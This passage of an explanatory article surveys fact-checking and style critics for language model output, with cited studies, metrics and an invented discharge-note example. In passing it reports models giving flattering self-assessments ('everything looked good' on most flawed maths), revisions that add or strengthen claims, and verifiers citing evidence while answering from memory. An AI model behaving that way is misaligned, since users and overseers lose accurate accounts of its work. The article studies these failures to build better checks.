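# Fact-checking critics and style critics for language model output

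## What each kind of critic checks

A critic is a model or program that reads a language model's output and reports faults in it. The model that wrote the output is the generator. The model that rewrites the text in response to a critique is the reviser. It is often the generator, run again with the critique in its prompt. Developers use critics because language models produce fluent text faster than people can check it, and some of that text is wrong or hard to read.

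A fact-checking critic compares the claims in a text with a reference, such as a supplied document, search results or an expert's answer, and reports any that the reference contradicts or doesn't support. A style critic compares the text's wording, tone, structure or readability with a rubric (a written list of requirements) or with examples of good writing.

Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026), a roadmap entry for the company's Copilot assistant, describes a system in which GPT drafts a response and Claude reviews it for accuracy, completeness and citation integrity. *EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) separates more of the roles in a system that turns real ambulance reports into synthetic conversations between medics, patients and bystanders. One model plans and drafts the conversation. A rule-based program compares the medical concepts in the draft with those in the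 report, and a language model compares the draft with a rubric that an emergency-medicine expert wrote. A refiner then rewrites the draft, for at most five rounds. In an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, the checkers accounted for the largest gain in factual accuracy.

Besides guiding a rewrite, a critique can warn a reader or serve as a training signal that users never see. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a text departs from its source, with an explanation that the reader can inspect. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a verifier model compares each answer with retrieved documents, and the answer earns a reward of 0 if it contradicts them anywhere and 1 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes answers that earn a 1 more likely.

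### Reference or rubric

The main difference between the two critics is whether a disputed verdict can be checked against a record. If a fact-checking critic flags a dose, anyone with access to the record can see whether the flag was right, but a competent editor may like a sentence that a style critic flags as stiff.

Ge and colleagues tested their concept checker with deliberately planted errors, ten invented concepts and ten missing ones per record. The checker found about 86% of the invented concepts and about 85% of the missing ones. They had no list of true style faults for testing the style checker, so they could only judge each of its critiques by hand. They marked 77% of the critiques as right, but they couldn't measure how many style faults the checker missed.

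A written rubric narrows the gap between fact-checking and style critics. Of the style checker's wrong critiques, 16% cited a rule that was not in the rubric, and 57% cited a real rule that the dialogue had not broken. A second reader can show that these critiques are mistaken. Which rules belong in the rubric, and how to apply the vaguer ones, are still matters of taste.

Studies mostly find that people agree more about factual faults than about style. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors marked faults in news articles and short answers. Their agreement on factual faults was 0.75 on Gwet's AC1, a score that corrects for chance and reaches 1 at perfect agreement. Agreement on style varied widely, from 0.51 for coherence to 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for structure, which here covers repetition and templated phrasing. Every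 category scored low on kappa, an older chance-corrected measure that runs low when a label is rare or very common, and even factual faults reached only 0.18.

In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare pairs of model outputs. Agreement was 0.78 on which output better covered the request, 0.64 on which better matched an author's style, and 0.40 on which one they would use as a basis for their own writing. The same annotators produced the same ordering a month later. This supports the contrast between checking facts and checking style only indirectly, because an output can cover a request without being accurate.

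Factual verdicts are not easy either. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) report that two of them labelled 150 medical claims as supported, contradicted or not stated, and agreed on only 64%. People can use a reference to settle a disagreement, but they still have to read it carefully.

### Factuality, faithfulness and omission

Fact-checking critics usually work on atomic claims, which are self-contained statements of a single fact extracted from a longer text. A claim can fail on factuality, which is agreement with established knowledge, or on faithfulness, which is agreement with the source the model was given. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) gives a wrong historical date as an example of a factuality failure, and a summary detail that the source does not support as an example of a faithfulness failure.

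A claim can pass a test of truth and fail a test of faithfulness to its source, or the reverse. Jang and colleagues warn in their annotation guide that a medically correct statement can still count as "not stated" because the patient's notes do not contain it. A summary that copies a mistake from the record is faithful but false. How often the two tests disagree depends on the model and the task. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that more than 70% of single-sentence news summaries distorted the article or added to it, and that over 90% of the added material was erroneous. The two tests therefore usually agreed on added material, but this may not hold for current models.

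Critics also need to handle contradicted and unsupported claims separately. Jang and colleagues give "Metformin is first-line therapy in type 1 diabetes" as an example of a contradicted claim, since a textbook can refute it. But no available reference confirms or refutes a remark that a finding is "seen in roughly 12% of such presentations." Jang and colleagues count such claims as fabrications but call the resulting rate an upper bound, because a larger reference collection would confirm some of them. A critic that flags every unsupported claim will therefore flag some true statements. Their scheme also places internal contradictions under faithfulness, as when a note calls kidney function normal and then adjusts a dose for kidney impairment. A critic can find these contradictions without an outside reference.

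"Faithfulness" has another meaning in research on reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model's written reasoning steps are faithful if they reflect how it actually reached its answer. A critic that compares text with a source does not test for this.

Checking claims doesn't catch omissions, because an omission makes no claim to check. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) criticizes the standard claim-checking methods for scoring what a model included and not what a good answer should contain. Under the reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, for example, an answer of "I do not know" escapes the penalty because it contradicts nothing. To catch omissions, a critic must also check whether the text includes what is in the reference, as the concept checker of Ge and colleagues does. When their generator made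 one pass over a correct list of concepts, 98% of the concepts in its plan were in the record, but the plan left out 28% of the record's concepts, so a critic that checked only what was in the plan would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A critic either flags a claim or passes it, and the claim is either wrong or correct, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are from an invented example in which a critic reads 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong.

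| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic flags it** | Hit: 80 | False alarm: 45 |
| **Critic passes it** | Miss: 20 | Correct pass: 855 |

- Recall is the share of genuine errors that the critic flags: hits / (hits + misses) = 80/100 = 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that point to genuine errors: hits / (hits + false alarms) = 80/125 = 64%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the critic flags: false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes) = 45/900 = 5%.

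More than a third of this critic's flags are mistaken, even though its false-alarm rate is only 5%. The error rate before review is 10% here, so correct claims outnumber wrong ones nine to one. The same critic would have lower precision on a draft with fewer errors, because it would catch fewer of them and flag slightly more correct claims by mistake.

Published labels can be confusing. Ge and colleagues use "FP" (false positive) for a concept that the generator invented and "FN" (false negative) for one that it left out. Both are faults in the dialogue, so a checker that flags an "FP" is correct.

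The table also assumes that someone can decide which flags should count. People disagree about which complaints are nitpicks, meaning true but too minor to be useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed human and AI review comments on journal papers. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time on whether a comment was correct and 60% of the time on whether it was significant. Part of that gap arises because the correctness scale had two levels and the significance scale had three. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was low for both, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. An evaluator who counts nitpicks as hits will give the same critic a higher score than one who doesn't, so evaluators should report whether they counted them.

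None of the three fractions measures whether a reviser can act on a critique. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), in which people criticise machine-written video captions, requires critiques to be accurate, complete and constructive. A constructive critique explains how to fix the error. Precision and recall roughly measure accuracy and completeness, but constructiveness needs its own test, such as checking whether the resulting rewrite is better.

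### An invented discharge note

The following case is invented. A hospital record lists apixaban, a blood thinner, at 5 mg twice daily, and gives the chest X-ray result as "possible pneumonia". A generator drafts this for the patient:

> The patient is to continue apixaban at a dosage of 5 mg once daily. Radiographic appearances remain in keeping with possible pneumonia.

The fact-checking critic splits the draft into atomic claims and compares each with the record. The drug, the tablet size and "possible pneumonia" all match, so they pass. The draft's "once daily" contradicts the record's "twice daily" and would halve the patient's daily dose from 10 mg to 5 mg, so the critic flags it. The reviser corrects the frequency, which makes the note accurate but leaves its prose as stiff as before.

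The style critic gets the same draft and no record. It marks both sentences as too formal for a patient and suggests a replacement:

> Keep taking apixaban 5 mg once a day. Your chest X-ray showed pneumonia.

The revised version is much easier to read. It still gives the wrong dose, because "once a day" is good English and the critic had nothing to compare it with. The revision also adds a second error by dropping "possible", probably as clutter, so the doctor's uncertainty is lost.

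If the draft had left out apixaban, a fact-checking critic that checks only the claims in the draft would not have flagged the note.

### Where wording changes the claim

The loss of "possible" is a case of meaning drift, a change in what a text claims caused by an edit meant to change only its wording. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real radiology report, which named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A language model's paraphrase attributed the enlarged space to the disease outright. The team scored many such rewrites with an LLM judge, a language model used to evaluate outputs. Most of the models they tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

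Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty separately from factuality, with good reason. The paraphrase "pneumonia" is unfaithful to a record of "possible pneumonia", even if the patient has the disease and the paraphrase is true. A fact-checking critic could catch this, provided it keeps the hedge when it extracts the claim.

Emphasis is harder to assign to one kind of critic. If a revision moves the instruction to stop a dangerous drug from the first line of a note to the last, below a paragraph on diet, each atomic claim still passes, but the patient may well miss the instruction. Omission is also hard to assign, because a style critic told to shorten a text has to decide which sentences are padding, and it could mistake a sentence about a follow-up scan for padding.

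Readers also mix the categories. When Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people, including writers, linguists and language-technology researchers, what makes text "slop", nine mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual faults and seven mentioned repetition. Someone who asks for a critic of "quality" may want both kinds of check without saying so.

Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then trains the model on the results. The principles mainly concern harm, such as whether an answer is toxic or helps with a crime. Like a style critic, this critic applies a written standard on which people may differ, but it is best treated as a third kind. It should flag accurate, well-written instructions for making a poison, which a fact-checking critic and a style critic would pass. It could easily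 miss the wrong apixaban dose, because nothing in the sentence looks harmful without the record.

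## Building a critic that checks facts

Most fact-checking critics work through the same six steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing pronouns with names and keeping negations.
3. Drop whatever no evidence could confirm or refute, such as opinions.
4. Fetch evidence for each remaining claim.
5. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.
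6. Report the claim with its label and the evidence.

The verifier is the model or program that does the labelling. Even a perfect verifier gives a useless answer if the earlier steps garble the claim.

### Splitting the text into claims

A hospital letter might contain the sentence "Mr Hale takes apixaban, and he was not given aspirin because it caused bleeding in 2019." A language model prompted to split this into separate claims should return "Mr Hale takes apixaban", "Mr Hale was not given aspirin" and "Aspirin caused bleeding in Mr Hale in 2019". If the model drops the "not", the critic will check the opposite of what the doctor wrote. The sentence also contains a fourth claim, that the bleeding was the reason for withholding aspirin, which the model will miss if it lists only the simple facts.

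Splitting removes context, so the critic has to put some back. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) treats dividing sentences and adding information to the pieces as complementary operations. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a system that does both with a language model. It reads each sentence along with its neighbours and works out what words such as "they" and "next year" refer to. It then writes the claims, with square brackets around anything it inferred from the context.

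Some sentences have two readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context doesn't show which reading is meant, Claimify sets the sentence aside instead of choosing one.

It is also unclear when to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, but also further, into claims such as "California exists". They don't treat finer splitting as better, because earlier studies found that it doesn't consistently improve fact-checking.

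The most common error in splitting a sentence into claims is to remove context and so change a claim's meaning. In another example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence describes John Smith defending government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and a splitter reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might then return evidence that he opposes regulating AI, and the critic would flag a correct sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson propose writing a second version of the claim with all the context restored, fetching evidence for each version separately, and comparing the verdicts, since missing context matters mainly when it changes the verdict.

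How often splitting goes wrong depends on the method. *VetScore* (2026), a fact-checking system for answers to veterinary questions, includes a hand check of 120 split passages, 11 of which had faults. Splitting had slightly changed the meaning of five, three were not fully split, two contained an unresolved reference such as a pronoun, and one produced uninformative claims. Correcting these faults barely changed the scores.

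Rigid splitting can do much more harm. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) made small language models split each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and check the parts separately. On FEVER, a benchmark of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, this cut Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Accuracy recovered to 78.7% when the model rechecked the evidence it had found for the parts against the whole claim. This recheck is a sensible addition to any critic that splits claims finely.

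Splitting too little causes the opposite error. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a multi-part statement was left unsplit, the verifier tended to mark all of it as supported even if the evidence covered only part of it.

### Dropping what cannot be checked

A critic that tries to verify every sentence will penalise a text for things that aren't assertions. *DecMetrics* (2025) identifies examples and hypothetical cases as content that a critic should leave out. Opinions are harder to handle because they can contain facts that a critic should check. The splitting prompt in *TriQua* (2026) treats a reported opinion as a fact about who holds it, so "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes a claim that critics expressed a positive view. The prompt also has a rule for sentences that mix fact and opinion, such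 as "The innovative Company X released Product Y", where a critic can check the release but not whether the company is innovative.

People find this sorting difficult too. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which sentences in Microsoft Copilot's answers contained factual claims. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, was only 0.44 in the first practice round. It rose to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements.

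Claimify drops a whole sentence if any ambiguity in it remains unresolved, even if the rest of the sentence is clear and checkable. The critic should list dropped sentences as unchecked, since a reader could easily assume that a sentence without a flag had passed.

### Finding evidence

The evidence can come from a document the user supplies or from a search. A supplied document is enough to test faithfulness, but a critic that tests factuality usually has to search, so its verdicts depend on what it finds that day. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* warns that web evidence can come from the wrong time, which matters most for claims about things that change.

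Search can also return results about the wrong subject. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If a splitter shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may return a John Miller who designs buildings. The critic would then mark the claim as supported and cite a source about the wrong person.

When a critic's search finds nothing about a claim, the critic should try another query or another page, and label the claim undecided if it still finds nothing. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. One biography stated that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. An annotator marked the claim as unsupported because Arbore's own Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, but the newspaper's page confirms it.

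For some claims, though, the lack of a mention in the source can be evidence against the claim. Min and colleagues also found a biography that credited the actress Julia Faye with a role in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other, and one of them probably would if the credit were real. This inference is reasonable for a film credit in a well-kept encyclopedia but weak for a private detail about an obscure person.

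### Reaching a verdict

A verifier can be a set of fixed rules, a small model trained for the job, or a prompted general language model. Rules take little compute and are predictable when the facts come from a closed list, like the medical concepts that Ge and colleagues check, but they do badly on free text. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions by hand and found about 401 of them wrong. When they tried to reproduce the labels automatically, a rule that flagged answers that shared too few words with the reference answer missed about half of the wrong ones.

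They also tested seven language models as judges, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. One prompt applied a faithfulness standard, which counts anything absent from the short reference answer as a fault. Another applied a factuality standard, which counts only contradictions and false details. The table shows the combined results for three of the judges.

| Judge | Standard in the prompt | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Wrong answers passed (of 401) |
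|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factuality | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factuality | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | 216 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B | Factuality | 26 | 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the correct answers. Many of these answers added a true detail that the one-line reference didn't contain. When Valjakka and colleagues deleted such details in a follow-up test, the false-alarm rate under this prompt fell from 53% to 23%. The same flags could be correct in a test of faithfulness.

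Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same prompt far more loosely, so even a capable model may not read "unsupported" as the builder meant it. The builder has to state whether a claim's absence from the reference counts as a fault. In their tests, a longer and more structured prompt made no detectable difference unless it also changed the standard. The factuality prompt removed most of the small Llama model's false alarms, but the model then passed 65% of the wrong answers.

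The factuality standard is hard to apply when the reference is one line long, because the judge presumably has to rely on memory to decide whether an added detail is true. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, with no evidence in its prompt, rated 82% of the facts in one model's biographies as true, whereas human annotators using Wikipedia found support for only 42.5%. When the researchers gave ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 47.6%.

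This is also the main argument against using the generator as its own verifier, because the gap in knowledge that produced a false claim is still there when the same model checks it. There is little evidence on whether models are also lenient towards their own text. Valjakka and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B with the factuality prompt missed 33% of its own wrong answers, 28% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's. These rates show no clear favouritism, but the researchers caution against reading much into these cases. A different model is the safer choice where the budget allows it, but good evidence probably matters more than which model does the checking.

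### Reporting the evidence

The critic's report should quote the passage behind each verdict, because a correct label can rest on irrelevant evidence. Dey and Collomosse used a separate model to judge whether the citation for each "supported" verdict established the claim. On one set of claims with evidence from several documents, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right label 67% of the time, but only 30% of its "supported" verdicts had an adequate citation. Some cited passages were about the right subject but the wrong date or event. In other cases, each document supported a different part of the claim, but the documents didn't all describe the same event.

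A citation in the text being checked also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences from Perplexity's search assistant and on 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore set the pattern for much of this work. Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, split each biography into atomic claims, and computed its factual precision:

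factual precision = supported claims / all claims

This formula measures the text, whereas a critic's precision measures the critic's flags. It assumes that nobody could dispute whether a claim is supported, that every claim matters equally, and that the reference doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. They are tolerable for biographies but not for discharge notes, because a wrong dose and a wrong ward number would count the same.

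Human annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 58%. Min and colleagues preferred claims to sentences because a sentence often mixed supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of ChatGPT's did. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so they built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each model. However, mistakes in both directions can cancel out in an average, so this result doesn't show that the method judges individual claims accurately, as a critic must.

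A model can raise its factual precision score by giving short answers that state only what it is sure of, and refusals don't count toward the score. Two small models in the study, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40%, though Alpaca gave about 17 facts per biography and Vicuna about 46. Vicuna's biographies therefore contained more than twice as many correct facts and more than twice as many errors.

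SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford University released in 2024, checks facts against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. According to Metropolitansky and Larson, it adds instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt and restores context in a separate step. It also checks whether each fact is relevant to the question.

SAFE's developers introduced a combined score, F1@K, to correct the bias towards short answers. The evaluator chooses K, the number of supported facts that a good answer should contain. If S is the number of supported facts in the answer, then:

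- P = S / all claims
- R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

R is a kind of recall, but it measures how much the answer contains, not how many errors a critic finds. If K is 20, an answer with 7 supported facts out of 17, about Alpaca's level, scores 0.38. One with 18 out of 45, about Vicuna's, scores 0.55, even though its precision is slightly lower. Because R counts any supported fact, an answer can reach K with trivia and still leave out what the user needed.

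Neowin, a technology news site, reported that SAFE agreed with human annotators in 72% of cases, was right in 76% of the disagreements, and cost a twentieth as much as human checking. If the 76% held for every disagreement, the annotators were wrong about 21% of the facts, so the comparison tests the quality of the human labels as much as it tests SAFE.

### Asking the model again

Some critics check facts without a reference by asking a language model about the same facts again and treating a changed answer as a sign of error. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ConFactCheck. It picks out names, dates and numbers in a text, and a small model writes a question for each. A language model, which may be the one that wrote the text, answers the questions, and another model compares the new answers with the original text.

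In one example, the text gives the years of Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. The second answer is 1978, 1986 and 2022, so ConFactCheck flags the years. If the second answer matches the text, ConFactCheck also checks the probabilities behind that answer. When the five most likely next tokens (words or word fragments) were almost equally probable, it treats the answer as a guess and flags the fact anyway.

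The appeal of ConFactCheck is its efficiency. It needed 3.8 model calls per question on average, against 20 for a version of SelfCheckGPT, an older method that samples many answers and looks for disagreement. The difference in time was proportionally smaller, at 9.5 seconds against 13.4 with Llama-3.1-8B.

Gupta and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. With Llama-3.1-8B, ConFactCheck beat SelfCheckGPT on one set of questions (0.66 against 0.54) but lost on two others and on biographies (0.86 against 0.92). A detector that flags answers at random scores about the same as the share of answers that are wrong, so these scores look better than they are. On one set of questions, the smallest model tested was wrong 69% of the time, so random flagging would score about 0.69, and ConFactCheck scored 0.74.

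Consistency is also only a proxy for truth, so ConFactCheck will pass a false claim that the model repeats consistently and with confidence. It has no source passage to show the reader. It makes most sense as a low-compute first filter where no reference exists.

### Training a verifier to depend on its evidence

A verifier can ignore a document and answer from memory even when the document is in its prompt. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this, because memory is often right. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test for it by removing the evidence. The verifier reads a claim and a document, gives a label, and cites the sentences that it used. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds. A verifier that depends on the document should switch to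 "not enough information". One of their measures is the share of its accuracy that the verifier loses after the first deletion:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion / accuracy before it)

On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini lost 55% of its accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B lost 44%. Memory doesn't explain all of the remaining accuracy, since a document may contain a second sentence that supports the claim. But Llama still had about a third of its original accuracy after four rounds of deletions.

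Their remedy is a training method called REAL. Each training claim appears twice, once with the full document and once with the evidence sentences removed. The verifier learns to label the first version correctly and cite the right sentences, and to answer "not enough information" for the second. Because FEVER's annotators didn't mark every relevant sentence, the researchers used three other language models to find more evidence and kept what a majority of them found. The table compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The last two were trained only on FEVER, and Climate-FEVER is a separate benchmark of claims about the climate.

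| Version | Accuracy on FEVER | Immediate sensitivity on FEVER | Accuracy on Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.1% | 43.8% | 69.4% |
| Standard training | 96.2% | 10.8% | 84.5% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% | 74.9% |

Standard training on claims and evidence raised the verifier's accuracy by 13 points, but its verdicts barely depended on whether the evidence was present. Deng and colleagues attribute this to memory. Another possible reason is that every example in standard training included enough evidence, so the model never learned when to abstain. Someone choosing a verifier by accuracy alone would have picked the one that was worst at detecting missing evidence.

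REAL's sensitivity reached 99% partly because it was trained on the same operation that the test uses. Its sensitivity stayed fairly high, at 92% to 96%, on three benchmarks outside the training data, but on Climate-FEVER it was almost ten points less accurate than standard training. The deletions seem to have caused that drop, since a version with the additional evidence but without the deletions scored 84.8%. The researchers had excluded claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so abstaining always counted as a mistake. In a hospital or a newsroom, some of those abstentions would be the right answer.

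### How accurate current verifiers are

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve language models and MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, on claims from 14 benchmarks. Each verifier had to decide whether the document paired with a claim supported it. The score was macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, scored highest at 88.7 out of 100, and MiniCheck scored 81.2.

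Claims that required several steps of reasoning were harder to check. On CoverBench, a benchmark that includes financial tables and structured data, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3. Seo and colleagues raised another small model's CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0 by training it on artificial claims that combine facts from several documents.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better on the same claims, but 2026 results from Valjakka and colleagues suggest that errors haven't disappeared. With the factuality prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 86% of answers and Claude Opus 4.7 on 88%. Some of the remaining disagreements will be human mistakes, and the judges had only short reference answers.

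A complete critic will probably do worse than the verifiers tested by Seo and colleagues, because it also has to split the text into claims and find the evidence. Their tests supplied the document and left out claims that made no sense alone. A builder also can't correct for a verifier's errors by subtracting a fixed amount. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic fact-checking scores misjudge the accuracy of different systems inconsistently, so they could rank two generators in the wrong order.

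### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

The tests also contain errors. Seo and colleagues had four language models check 1,749 claims, and collected 344 cases where a model disagreed with the benchmark's label and three LLM judges found nothing wrong with the model's reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that 117 of these claims (6.7% of the 1,749) had the wrong label and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a verifier had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

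Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without worked examples from 76.0 to 86.0. MiniCheck, which had ranked second of nine verifiers, above o1, fell to fifth. The review could find only label errors that at least one model had disputed, so some errors that the models shared with the annotators probably remain. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many unclear claims and rebalanced the rest.

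Labels from a single annotator are especially risky. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators marked whether sentences were supported by retrieved documents. After two rounds of training, they were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

A critic can appear to make a mistake when the benchmark's label is at fault. Gupta and colleagues list as a failure one of ConFactCheck's flags on an answer that correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but gave its construction date as 1952. The flag was right, since the building was built between 1871 and 1888, but the answer was labeled correct because the benchmark's reference covered only the name. Anyone testing a critic should therefore reread the cases where it disagrees with the labels before counting them as the critic's mistakes.

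## Building a critic that revises style without changing the facts

Building a style critic starts with a rubric and a few short passages in the desired style. The critic model checks the draft against both and, for each violation, quotes the faulty phrase, names the rule and proposes a replacement. A reviser applies the replacements, and the critic checks the new draft. The loop ends when the critic finds no more violations or after a set number of rounds.

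This loop produces smoother text fairly easily, but most of the work goes into keeping the reviser from changing what the text claims.

### The loop in Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) built an early version of the loop from one language model and three prompts, one each for writing a draft, criticising it and revising it. The critique prompt contained worked examples of feedback that pointed to specific phrases and proposed a concrete change. The revision prompt included all the earlier drafts and critiques so the model could avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ran for at most four rounds.

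They tried it on seven tasks, some of which were matters of taste. These are the scores for GPT-4:

| Task | Taste or right answer? | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Taste | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing a text's sentiment | Taste | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Taste | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Mostly taste | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 required concepts | Checkable | 15.0 | 45.0 |
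| Speeding up code | Checkable | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving maths problems | Right answer | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The rows use different measures, so their gains can't be compared directly, but maths still stands out. GPT-4 had little room to improve, but GPT-3.5 started at 64.1% and gained nothing. When ChatGPT reviewed its own maths, its feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Gains rose to at least five points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong.

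The task with required concepts gained 30 points even though its result is checkable, so taste doesn't fully explain the pattern. A more likely explanation is that a missing concept is visible on the page, while a wrong step in a calculation can look fine. A wrong dose in a discharge note is more like the calculation error.

The gains on matters of taste also don't show that the content stayed the same. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the critique is that the reply gives no information about the sport. The revised reply adds that table tennis requires quick reflexes and good hand-eye coordination. This is true and harmless, but the reviser made the text more engaging by adding claims.

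### Writing the rubric

"Make this clearer" doesn't tell the critic what is wrong with a text or what it must leave alone. A model following it could easily treat "possible" as clutter. An invented rule for discharge notes shows the alternative:

> Flag any medical term that a patient would have to look up, and any sentence longer than 25 words. Quote the phrase, name the rule and propose a replacement. Keep every number, unit, name, negation and hedge. If you cannot fix a fault without changing one of these, report the fault and leave the text unchanged.

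The quotation lets a second reader check whether the text breaks the rule. This matters because, in the tests by Ge and colleagues, more than half of the style checker's wrong critiques cited a real rule that the dialogue hadn't broken. The last sentence covers cases where the rules conflict, such as when a sentence needs 27 words to keep its hedges. Without it, the model has to break one rule or the other.

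Some evidence suggests that specific critiques work better than generic ones. When Madaan and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's specific feedback with generic feedback, its score for reversing sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no feedback it fell to 0. For speeding up code, generic feedback lowered the score much less, from 27.5 to 26.0.

*Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of how writing style affects AI peer reviewers, includes a list of "content integrity rules" that is a good model for the part of a rubric that protects the facts. The rules require the reviser to keep everything stated in the original, add nothing, copy technical terms and names exactly, and keep the text at about the same length. The length rule is useful because padding tends to add claims and cutting tends to remove them, but it won't suit a rubric meant to shorten the text.

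A style rule can also undermine the protections. One instruction in the same study, for imitating non-native English, requires the model to make epistemic distinctions (differences in how sure the writer is, such as between "may" and "probably") "slightly less fine-grained" while preserving the strength of the claims. A model would struggle to blur these distinctions and still keep the strength of every claim.

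Naming a genre is risky for a similar reason. When Belem and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to paraphrase sentences that reported scientific findings, it changed how certain the sentence sounded in 48.1% of cases. When they asked it to rewrite the sentences as if for *The New York Times*, it did so in 74.8%. The rewrites followed conventions of science journalism, such as opening with "Scientists have" and using stronger verbs like "discovered". A rubric should therefore list specific features, such as short sentences and everyday words, instead of specifying "the style of a news story".

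The example passages should come from the same type of document, and at least one should show an edit that keeps a hedge. For instance, "appearances in keeping with possible pneumonia" could become "your X-ray shows signs that could be pneumonia". Belem and colleagues suggest such examples as a remedy for lost hedges but didn't test them.

### How often rewriting changes the content

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared edits by models with edits by people. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with expert feedback and the student's own revision. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku) revised the same first drafts using the same feedback, under instructions that ranged from fixing only the grammar to expanding the essay.

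The researchers measured the changes with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings slightly and in varied directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal or grammar-only edits.

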